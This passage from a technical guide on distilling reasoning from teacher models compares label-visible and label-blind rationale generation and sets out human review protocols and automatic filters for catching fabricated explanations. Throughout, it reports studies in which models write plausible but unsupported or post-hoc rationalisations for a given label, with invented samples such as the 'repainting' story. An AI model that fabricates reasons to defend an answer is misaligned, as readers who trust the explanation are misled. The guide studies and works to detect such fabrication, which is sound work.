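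All these rates depend on the model and the prompt, so it makes sense to measure the rate for the teacher being used. One way is to flip the labels on 200 items known to be labelled correctly, run the usual label-visible prompt, and count how many of the rationales support the wrong label. If 150 do, then at the same rate about 600 of the 800 wrong labels would get supporting rationales. The true number is likely to be higher, because randomly flipped labels are often easy to spot, as Zuo and colleagues point out, whereas real annotation errors were plausible enough for an annotator to make.

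### SCOTT and contrastive decoding

A teacher can also fail to justify the label it is shown. In a preliminary check of 100 GPT-3 rationales, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *SCOTT* that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. One of their examples asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. When the teacher was given the answer "no", ordinary decoding produced "The back is a part of the body. The back is not a fruit," followed by the answer.

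Their remedy was contrastive decoding, which favours words that become more likely because of the answer. The teacher picks each token by

$$t_i^{*}=\arg\max_{t_i}\Big[\log P(t_i\mid p,q,a^{*},t_{<i})+G(t_i\mid a^{*})\Big]$$

$$G(t_i\mid a^{*})=\log\frac{P(t_i\mid p,q,a^{*},t_{<i})}{P(t_i\mid p,q,a',t_{<i})}$$

Here p is the set of demonstrations, q the question, a* the correct answer, t₍<i₎ the text so far, and a′ a decoy, which is either an empty string or a wrong answer. The first term favors likely tokens, as usual. The second, G, is positive if the correct answer makes a token more likely than the decoy does, negative if the decoy makes it more likely, and zero if the answer makes no difference. "The back is not a fruit" is about as likely whatever the answer is, so G adds almost nothing to its score.

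Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model whose token probabilities they could read. Three annotators judged 100 rationales from each method. The share that justified the answer was 48% with ordinary decoding, 58% with an empty decoy and 63% with a wrong answer as the decoy. The share that added new information was 65%, 77% and 82%, respectively. Agreement between the annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.26). Even with the best method, more than a third of the rationales failed to support a known answer.

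Contrastive decoding is meant to prevent empty rationales, but it may make fabrication worse. In an invented example, the teacher has written "The bridge closed for" and is choosing between "repairs" and "repainting". "Repairs" has a probability of 0.40 under either label. "Repainting" has a probability of 0.10 under "not supported" and 0.01 under "supported". Ordinary decoding picks "repairs". Contrastive decoding picks "repainting", because its score, using natural logarithms, is −2.30 + 2.30 = 0, while the score for "repairs" is −0.92 + 0 = −0.92. The formula favors tokens that fit the label, whether or not the passage supports them.

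### A controlled comparison on mathematics and code

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out to isolate what the student loses when the teacher sees the answer, which none of the experiments discussed so far does. They had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for mathematics problems under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains that reached the correct answer, and only for the 935 problems where both prompts produced such a chain. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each set of chains.

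On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained model scored 95.2%, the label-blind student 95.1%, and the label-visible student 78.9%. Training on the model's own label-blind chains therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, while training on label-visible chains lowered it by about 16 percentage points. The table gives these and the other comparisons as averages over three training runs. Losses are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

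| Test | Label-blind | Label-visible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad mathematics) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
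| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

The loss mostly grows with difficulty. There was none on the easiest level of MATH-500, and it averaged 20.1 points on the two hardest levels. For the code tests, the researchers trained separate students on 379 programming problems. They showed the teacher a reference solution in one arm but not the other, and in both arms they kept only programs that passed every test. The HumanEval+ result is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so MBPP+ is the stronger evidence for code. The differences on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond are within noise.

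The chains written with the answer shown were shorter, which might have explained the loss. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each chain written without the answer to the length of its counterpart and trained the student on the shortened chains. The student still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

They traced the damage to chains that state the answer early. Writing pos(c) for the point at which chain c first mentions the correct answer, as a fraction of its length, the answer-first rate of a set of chains C is

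$$\mathrm{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{pos}(c)<0.2\big]$$

or the share that mention it in the first fifth. The rate was 26.6% for blind chains and 47.4% for the others. The students picked up the habit: on MATH-500, where neither could see an answer, their rates were 36.5% and 48.7%. The label-visible student also failed to reach any answer within its token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind one. It had learned from short chains that headed for a known destination, and without one it wrote at length and often didn't finish.

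Splitting the label-visible chains gives stronger evidence than the rates do. A student trained on the 438 chains that stated the answer early scored 64.2%, and a student trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Students trained on blind chains for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems didn't cause the gap. The researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each of the 438 chains, about 1.4% of a typical chain, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

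The wording of the request affected accuracy more than whether the answer was visible. With the answer still in the prompt, telling the model to derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end raised accuracy from 78.9% to 90.7%, cutting the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions, which the paper calls "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore lowered accuracy by about a point, and the request to argue towards it accounted for the rest of the loss.

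The matched design leaves out problems that the teacher can't solve blind, which are the ones for which people most want to show the answer. A replica of STaR, which shows the answer only after a failed attempt, covers these problems. Adding the rescued chains (those written after seeing the answer) to the blind ones lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.2% to 91.2%, although every rescued chain reached the correct answer. Rescued chains made up about 46% of the combined data. For a weaker model, where they made up 28%, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

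The loss varies widely between models, from 1.2 to 29.8 points on MATH-500 across the eight tested. It correlated strongly with how much seeing the answer raised a model's answer-first rate (0.96, though with only eight models the 95% interval is 0.79 to 0.99). Anyone choosing a teacher can measure that rise before training. Chains from two other model families also harmed a Qwen3-8B student, by 10.2 and 14.8 points. Label-visible data can still be better than none. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 79.6% to 82.4%, though blind chains raised it to 89.7%.

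### Anchoring, and why hiding the answer can backfire

If an early mention of the answer does so much harm, telling the teacher not to mention it seems like an obvious fix. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this on a different kind of data, namely open-ended requests to chatbots, paired with full written responses. The teacher sees the request and the response and writes the reasoning that might have come between them. The researchers define three measures of how strongly a rationale depends on the answer, which they call anchoring. In the notation used above, with the response as y, the first is lexical anchoring:

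$$A_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\sum_{w}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min\big(\mathrm{tf}_r(w),\mathrm{tf}_y(w)\big)}{\sum_{w}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\mathrm{tf}_y(w)}$$

The sums run over content words w that occur in the answer but not in the question. The tf terms count how often a word occurs in the rationale or the answer, and idf gives rare words more weight. The result is the share of the answer's distinctive wording that appears in the rationale.

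Trajectory anchoring concerns the process of writing:

$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y,r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. The bracketed term is how much seeing the answer reduces that uncertainty at position t, and the formula averages it over the rationale. A student doesn't get this reduction because it has to write the rationale without seeing the answer.

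Probabilistic anchoring runs the other way and measures how much the rationale gives away about the answer:

$$A_{\text{prob}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(y\mid x,r)-\ell(y\mid x)}{-\ell(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and "clip" limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a model gives a one-token label a probability of 0.5 before reading the rationale and 0.9 after, the score is 0.85. A good rationale should make its answer more predictable, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. The sound rationale for the bridge item and the repainting story could easily score the same.

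The instruction to hide the answer read, "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." A stronger version added threats. Compared with a plain label-visible prompt, both slightly reduced lexical anchoring, from 41.9 to about 40 on a scale where 0 is the level of a rationale written without seeing the label. But trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5 with the first version and 52.7 with the stronger one. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. The model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away.

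The comparison suggests that mechanism, but the evidence for it is modest. When the researchers repeated the measurement with Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 and 50.4. An earlier version of their measure had also shown a rise, but it largely disappeared once they recalibrated the measure against rationales written blind.

Their alternative is to have the teacher first write a skeleton, which is a list of steps. Each step has a tag, such as PLAN, RETR (retrieval), INFR (inference) or EVAL (evaluation), and a short description that contains no results. The teacher then writes the full rationale from the skeleton, while still seeing the answer. For the bridge item, the skeleton could be "RETR: find the cause the passage gives. EVAL: compare it with the cause in the claim. SUMM: say whether they match." This method reduced trajectory anchoring to 33.3 and also lowered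 the other two measures. In another variant, they fine-tuned the teacher to write in this format, because a prompted teacher sometimes left out tags or put results in the skeleton.

They then trained several student models on 100,000 requests. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on two tests that resemble the training data and two that don't.

| Rationales used for training | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
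|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain label-visible prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Stronger version of the same | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, prompted | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton gave the best results throughout. Hiding the answer helped a little on three of the tests, and clearly hurt on long conversations.

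The fall on AIME, from 70.0 to 33.3, looks like an extreme case of what Lee and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence because there is no AIME score from a student trained on blind rationales for the same requests. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the training data contained little competition mathematics, so some of the fall may have come from the data rather than from showing the answer. The same goes for the drop on GPQA-Diamond, where Lee and colleagues saw no difference between their two students.

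### Whether the two results conflict

In one paper, the instruction "derive the solution and state the answer at the end" recovered most of the loss. In the other, "reason step by step and don't reveal the answer until the end" achieved little. The instructions are so similar that the different results are hard to explain, but the first emphasizes deriving the solution, while the second mainly tells the teacher what not to do. If this difference explains the results, the derivation instruction works for the same reason as the skeleton, which also gives the teacher a specific task.

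The data probably matter at least as much. A teacher can do a whole calculation in mathematics while holding back the answer until the end, because the answer is one number. An answer to an open-ended request is several paragraphs long and may involve no derivation, so a teacher that mustn't reveal its content has little left to write about.

The baselines also differ. Peng and colleagues' neutral prompt is a request for reasoning that connects the question to the answer, so it is closer to Lee and colleagues' harmful prompt than to their neutral ones. The results are therefore compatible, but nobody has tried both instructions on both kinds of data. For the claims dataset, where the label is short and the model has to compare the passage with the claim, the derivation instruction seems likely to work better.

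### Fabrication with the label hidden

Both papers measure harm to the student's reasoning. Neither counts fabricated facts, so neither shows that a label-blind teacher invents less.

Models fabricate content even when they write rationales without seeing the label. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an image with text is harmful and explain their verdicts. They split each rationale into single visual facts and had a verifier check each fact against the image. When a 7-billion-parameter model simply reasoned before answering, between 19% and 27% of the facts were unsupported, depending on the dataset. When a method let a larger model inspect parts of the image, accuracy on one dataset rose from 69.3% to 82.8%, but the share of supported facts fell from 80.6% to 74.1%.

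*SMART* (2026) reports a similar problem in claim verification, which is close to the task in the running example. Models often reached a correct "refute" label through reasoning that didn't support it. Discounting those labels lowered measured accuracy by 3.5% to 46.3% for ordinary chains of thought, with larger drops for smaller models.

Hiding the label doesn't prevent post-hoc rationalisation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing a model's chain of thought changed its answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The models had mostly settled on an answer before writing any reasons, so even a rationale written without the label may be a defence of the teacher's own guess.

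### The case for showing the label

A teacher given the correct label can write rationales for items it can't solve on its own. Without these items, the training data is easier than the task and contains no explanations of the cases the student is most likely to get wrong. In the original STaR experiments, adding rationales written with the answer visible improved accuracy on commonsense questions, and Kim and colleagues gave the teacher the answers for the whole CoT Collection.

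Showing the label can also produce better training data than blind generation, at least for open-ended requests. In a smaller test on 16,000 requests, Peng and colleagues compared their methods with a strong model that answered each request three times without seeing the label and kept its best attempt. The student trained on those attempts scored 46.7 on ArenaHard. The student trained with the plain label-visible prompt scored lower, at 44.0, but the students trained with the prompted skeleton and the fine-tuned skeleton scored 48.2 and 55.1.

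The lack of any loss on multiple-choice tests suggests that some tasks are simply less exposed. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, offer a possible reason. They gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning and made them answer at once. On AIME, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came only when the text already stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, 64.4% came earlier, because the models could often pick the right option from what they knew. If a student can recognise an answer without deriving it, a habit of skipping the derivation costs it less. (The weaker models were reading the reasoning and not training on it, so this is only indirect support.)

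There is also some evidence that the label hardly changes what a teacher writes. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares rationales that the same teacher wrote with and without the label and reports an average similarity of about 92%. The paper concludes that showing the label may have little influence when the teacher would have given the correct answer anyway. But the label isn't needed for those items. Similarity scores, like ROSCOE's faithfulness score, can also easily miss an invented detail.

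### Which to choose

If the student has to work out its answer in several steps, as in mathematics or code, the teacher should write without seeing the label, and a filter should then remove rationales whose answers don't match it. If the student will state its label first and then explain it, showing the teacher the label is reasonable, because the student will also be explaining a label already given. That student will also learn to defend its own mistakes, so the training data should include some cases where the right response is "cannot explain". For tasks in between, such as multiple-choice questions and short judgements, there is only weak evidence that showing the label does harm, and a better reason to withhold it at first is that some labels are wrong.

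For the claims dataset, the teacher should therefore write its first rationales without seeing the labels. People then review the 3,872 cases where the teacher's label differs from the recorded one. Where the recorded label is wrong, the blind rationale can stay, because it already ends at the corrected label. In the other 3,136 cases the recorded label is right, so the teacher can write a new rationale with the label visible, after being told to work from the passage and state the label last. Label-visible rationales would then make up 7.8% of the data, and 64 rationales would still support a wrong label. The dataset builder should record which prompt produced each rationale, so that reviewers can compare the two groups when they check for unsupported content.

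## Reading a sample by hand to find fabricated explanations

The most direct way to find unsupported content is to have people read a random sample of the rationales and compare each one with its input. In the protocol below, readers check every statement before judging a rationale overall, because a fabricated explanation like the repainting story can make a good overall impression.

1. Remove anything that shows which teacher or prompt produced each rationale, and shuffle the sample. Otherwise readers may go easier on a model they trust.
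2. Read the passage and the claim, and write down a label before looking at the rationale.
3. Split the rationale into single statements, each of which could be true or false on its own.
4. Give each statement one of four marks. It is *found in the input* if the passage states it or it plainly follows from the passage. It is *true background knowledge* if the project's written rule permits it and the reader has confirmed it. It is *contradicted* if the passage or a well-established fact rules it out. Anything else is *unsupported*.
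5. Judge the whole rationale. Check whether its statements justify the label or merely restate it.

A rationale counts towards the defect rate if at least one of its statements is contradicted or unsupported. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a similar rule to 5,767 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people highlighted any words that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The paper treats an answer as hallucinated if it contains any highlighted words, which gives a rate of 29.6%.

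### The two bridge rationales, line by line

For the bridge item, the sound rationale is "The passage gives no cause for the repairs, so it does not support the claim about flood damage." The fabricated one is "The bridge closed for repainting, not because of flood damage."

| Rationale | Statement | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | There were repairs. | Found in the input | "closed for repairs" |
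| Sound | The passage gives no cause for them. | Found in the input | The whole passage names none. |
| Sound | The passage does not support the claim about flood damage. | Found in the input | This follows from the line above. |
| Fabricated | The bridge closed. | Found in the input | "The bridge closed" |
| Fabricated | The reason was repainting. | Unsupported | The passage mentions repairs but not paint. |
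| Fabricated | Flood damage was not the reason. | Unsupported | The repairs may have followed a flood. |

The last line is the easiest to get wrong because it sounds like the label "not supported". That label only means that the passage doesn't back the claim, whereas the last line makes the claim false. A reader who skips step 3 will probably miss this second fault and notice only the paint, if anything.

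The protocol also yields a rate per statement. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) calculates the share of faulty claims in each rationale, then averages those shares. For the two bridge rationales, that average is 33% (none of the three statements is faulty in one, and two of three are in the other), while the defect rate is 50%. Anyone publishing a figure should state which of the two rates it is.

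### How often readers miss a fault

A false statement is easy to overlook when the answer is right. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. They called a rationale useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated the movement to the late 1600s, about two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. The rationale still counted as useful because readers who believed it reached the correct answer, "yes".

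Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often readers notice faults like this. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text. The researchers took explanations they had checked for errors, left some unchanged, and altered others by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

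Workers flagged 66.3% of the explanations with an invented detail, 69.0% of those with a contradiction, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the clean ones. They missed about a third of the fabrications even though they had been asked directly about errors. Workers who missed a fault trusted the system almost as much as those who had read a clean explanation (3.12 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed one rated it 1.99. Workers also flagged explanations with hedged wording more often than those with confident wording (50.4% against 40.5%). They answered a single yes-or-no question after something like ordinary skimming, so readers who follow the protocol should do better.

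Readers who skim also tend to rely on the explanation instead of the source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Each worker saw 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. One kind was a single explanation and another was an argument for each side, both written by GPT-3.5. The table below gives the workers' accuracy with four of the five kinds, split by whether the single explanation reached the right verdict.

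| Help shown with the claim | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. The fifth group saw both the passages and the explanation, but its accuracy was only 43% when the explanation was wrong, not significantly better than with the explanation alone. Showing people the source evidently doesn't protect them enough from a wrong explanation, so in step 2 of the protocol the reader commits to a label before reading the rationale. Si and colleagues did not test that order.

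Workers often said that an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Requiring the teacher to quote its evidence can therefore make a careless reader more trusting, so the reader needs to look up the quotation. Workers who recognized a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that explanations make people rely more on wrong answers and that visible inconsistencies reduce this effect, though the repainting story contains no inconsistency.

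That study used GPT-3.5, which is obsolete, and "wrong" meant a wrong verdict. A fabricated reason for a correct label is probably harder to catch, because a reader who works out the label independently will reach the same label the rationale supports.

The layout of a rationale also affects how easily readers find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, put one error into each of 42 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 and asked 50 people, recruited in university classes, to find the faulty step. They found it 95.5% of the time when the reasoning was a plain sequence of steps, but only 57.1% of the time when the model first set out a plan and then carried it out. The plan format also drew more false alarms on correct reasoning (19.2% against 7.7%), yet more participants chose it as their overall favourite than any other format.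 The formats also differed in length and wording, so the exact gaps may not hold for other rationales. Still, errors are easier to find when the teacher model writes short, plain sentences.

### Knowledge-grounded rationales and readers' preferences

Giving the teacher retrieved facts should make it less likely to invent them. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to rationales produced this way. A smaller model first answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and elementary science. GPT-3.5 then received each question, that model's answer and relevant facts from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and had to argue for the answer and against the other options.

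In the first study, three crowdworkers compared each of 250 GPT-3.5 rationales with a crowd-written one for the same question. They preferred the GPT-3.5 rationale 67.2% of the time. They rated GPT-3.5's rationales higher for giving new information, arguing convincingly against the other options and fully justifying the choice, but also found them more repetitive. The two kinds scored about the same on factuality, so the results give little sign that workers preferred GPT-3.5's rationales because they were better supported. Workers also had no reason to look for faults, because the study used only correct answers and they were told to accept each answer even if they disagreed.

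An automatic comparison matched at least one statement to a retrieved fact in up to 80.4% of the rationales. The remaining statements may have had no support in the retrieved facts, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales were not entirely grounded in the retrieved knowledge.

A separate study, with 22 employees of an industrial research lab, included wrong answers. Participants answered 15 questions, seeing the model's answer and GPT-3.5's rationale only after giving their own. The model was right 66% of the time for half of the participants and 90% for the other half. GPT-3.5's rationales supported every answer, right or wrong. People in the 66% group had less confidence in the rationales, and thought less even of those for answers they agreed with. They could react this way because they knew enough about everyday matters to recognise a wrong answer, which someone reading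 about an unfamiliar bridge could not do.

Mishra and colleagues then added a review step. GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, and the system produced a rationale only if the majority answer matched the smaller model's. This prevented rationales for 110 of 155 wrong answers on the science questions (71%) and 187 of 321 on the everyday ones (58%). With only one GPT-3.5 answer per question, the figures were 102 and 166, respectively. The reviewer was a model that checked only the answers, so this step has the same weaknesses as a label-agreement filter.

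### Published spot checks

Many papers that generate explanations mention a human check, but few report how many explanations failed it. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) is an exception. Crowdworkers read 40 of a judge model's explanations for its verdicts on hallucinated answers, and decided whether each explanation was correct and comprehensive.

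Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, generated roughly 3,000 questions about people's emotions, with explanations, and inspected 50 of them. They found explanations that used information absent from the scenario. They corrected these and refined their prompts and filters, but they don't report how many explanations had this fault, so readers can't estimate how common it was in the other items.

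The largest check is in *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), which gave OpenAI's o1 news paragraphs and tweets with their correct labels and had it explain why each was or was not propaganda. Three people rated every explanation in the test sets. The table compares these checks with the acceptability study by Mishra and colleagues, in which crowdworkers rated rationales one at a time.

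| Source | Sample | Readers | What they judged | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target-Aware Curation* | 40 | Crowdworkers | Correct and comprehensive, yes or no | 0.85 and 0.95 | 10% and 5% failed |
| Sreedar and colleagues | 50 | Two annotators | Label and explanation appropriate to the scenario | Kappa 0.78 | No fault rate |
| Hasanain and colleagues | 2,248 | Three raters each | Faithfulness, clarity, plausibility, informativeness | 0.89 to 0.95 | Averages of 4.26 to 4.76 out of 5; no fault rate |
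| Mishra and colleagues | 250 from each of two datasets | Three crowdworkers each | Overall acceptability | Alpha 0.12 and 0.15 | Averages of 5.83 and 5.89 out of 7 |

The only two fault rates come from two groups of 20, so they amount to about three bad explanations. They count both wrong and incomplete explanations as faults.

An average score doesn't show what share of explanations are faulty. The English explanations in PropXplain averaged 4.72 for faithfulness, which could mean that nearly all of them scored between 4 and 5, or that 93% scored 5 and 7% scored 1. PropXplain's agreement index compares the spread of the ratings with the widest possible spread, so it is high whenever raters give mostly fours and fives, whether or not they pick out the same bad explanations.

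Later work can rely on an earlier check without repeating it. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, used the PropXplain procedure to generate explanations for roughly 20,000 more English items. To save money, they cited the earlier ratings instead of having people rate the new explanations. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reuses explanations of hateful memes from another dataset and describes them as "human-verified". A user can't tell from that phrase alone how many explanations failed or what happened to them.

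What a check can find also depends on the question readers are asked. In *DetoxLLM* (2024), two annotators graded ChatGPT's explanations of toxic text and found them mostly relevant, comprehensive and convincing, but a fabricated reason can have all three qualities. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) compares model-written and human-written explanations for 10 claims. The model's explanations scored clearly higher for persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67) but about the same for soundness (3.67 against 3.63). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the 12 participants ranked three explanations of each claim, which shows which one is best but not whether it is free of faults.

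### Measuring agreement between readers

At least two people should read the same rationales independently, because even a careful reader makes mistakes. For *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), one researcher judged whether 100 model-written shopping queries kept to the shopper's stated intent, without seeing the verdicts of a committee of models. The researcher then rechecked 16 cases where the committee had unanimously disagreed with the researcher's judgment, and found 11 mistakes of their own, such as missing a requirement.

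The usual measure of agreement between two readers is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each reader kept the same number of each verdict but assigned them to items at random. The shopping study is a real example in which the second reader was the model Claude Opus 4.7, but the arithmetic is the same for two people.

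| | Model: hallucinated | Model: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: hallucinated | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Researcher: faithful | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agreed on 23 + 68 = 91 items, so p_o is 0.91. By chance, both would choose "hallucinated" for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of items and "faithful" for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so p_e is 0.60. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.775. These counts use labels the researcher corrected after rechecking only the cases where the committee disagreed. This selective rechecking tends to raise agreement with models. Readers should calculate kappa on their first, independent verdicts and discuss disagreements afterwards.

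When faults are rare, kappa can be low even if two readers agree on most of the sample. Suppose two readers each flag 10 of 200 rationales from the claims dataset, with five in common. They agree on 95% of the sample, more than in the table, but kappa is only 0.47 because readers who each flag 5% would agree on 90.5% by chance. Gwet's AC1, an alternative, estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share flagged, and gives 0.94 for the same verdicts. Neither coefficient shows that the readers agreed on only five of the 15 rationales that at least one of them flagged, so a report should include the four counts alongside any coefficient.

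Agreement between readers depends heavily on the material they are given. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared model answers with verified answers and supporting evidence, and kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), three annotators decided whether answers were supported or unfaithful and reached only 0.46 on a version of kappa for more than two readers. The researchers had deliberately made that sample difficult by favouring answers that shared few words with the reference. Sorting faults into types is harder than spotting them. Annotators for *HIVE* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.88 on whether an output was correct and 0.80 on the type of hallucination. Readers using the protocol can likewise expect to agree more on whether a rationale is faulty than on whether a statement is unsupported or contradicted. If they keep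 disagreeing over background knowledge, the written rule probably needs another example or two.

### When readers need expertise

Any careful reader can check most of the claims dataset, because the passage contains the evidence. Expertise matters when a reader can't tell whether a statement is true background knowledge. "Floodwater can weaken a bridge's foundations" is common knowledge, but a statement about how a drug affects the heart needs a clinician to check it.

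General readers and experts can divide the work. For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), 11 general readers rated how clear the rationales were, and nine people trained in propaganda analysis judged their logic and whether they kept to the right propaganda technique. Neither group knew where a rationale came from. In the protocol, general readers can mark every statement they can settle from the input and pass only the rest to an expert, who then reads a few lines instead of the whole sample.

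### Planting known faults

Two readers who agree may both have missed the same fabrication. To estimate how many faults they miss, someone can take rationales already known to be sound, insert one fault into each, and mix them into the sample without telling the readers which they are. If s is the share of planted faults that readers catch, f the share of sound rationales they wrongly flag, and d the true defect rate, then the share a that they flag among the ordinary rationales is

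$$a=s\,d+f\,(1-d),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

Park and colleagues found rates for invented details that give s = 0.663 and f = 0.155. If readers with these rates flagged 20% of a sample, the true defect rate would be about 9%, and most of the flags would be false alarms.

A second person can remove most false alarms by checking every flag against the passage, which brings f close to zero and reduces the formula to a/s. Suppose readers catch 30 of 40 planted faults, and the second person confirms faults in 12 of 200 ordinary rationales. The raw defect rate is 6%, and the corrected one is 0.06 / 0.75 = 8%. For the whole dataset that means 3,200 defective rationales instead of 2,400, before any allowance for sampling error. (These figures are illustrative.)

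The correction depends on the quality of the planted faults. Two annotators checked the edits made by Park and colleagues and found the intended error in 95.8% of cases and an unintended one in 3.3%. The mix of faults also matters, because readers catch contradictions far more often than missing steps. When Park and colleagues had a model classify the errors in unedited explanations from six models, missing steps were the most common kind. Planting only contradictions would therefore overestimate how often readers catch faults. Fabrications the teacher produced, such as the repainting story, make better test items than ones a person writes, which may be easier to spot. Whoever plants the faults also needs to keep a list of them so that none ends up in the training data.

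Planted faults test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, but a more careful reader can look for other kinds among the rationales that the first check accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a check in which experts reread 100 of the 300 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. They read all 11 claims that a second judge had disputed and 89 of the other 289. Disputed claims made up 11% of the sample but only 3.7% of the pool, so the researchers weighted each group by its share of the pool. Without the weights, they would have overstated the rate of missed errors about threefold.

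## Automatic filters and what each one can see

Reading 40,000 rationales by hand is impractical, so projects run the full set through automatic filters. Each filter measures something narrower than whether every statement has support, and misses faults outside what it measures. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from least to most expensive.

| Filter | What it computes | Faults it can catch | Faults it lets through |
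|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length rules | Patterns in the text | Cut-off or garbled text, restatements in a known template | Any fluent false statement |
| Label agreement | Whether the rationale's verdict matches the recorded label | Reasoning that ends at the other label | Any fault that ends at the recorded label |
| Grounding model | Whether the source supports a statement | Contradictions, added facts | Invalid steps between supported statements, empty restatements |
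| LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or reject rationales) | A verdict or score | Potentially any | Errors it overlooks, often those behind a correct answer |
| Prediction test | Whether the rationale makes the label easier to predict | Irrelevant steps, steps that point to the other label | False statements and restatements that point to the label |

### Format, length and duplicates

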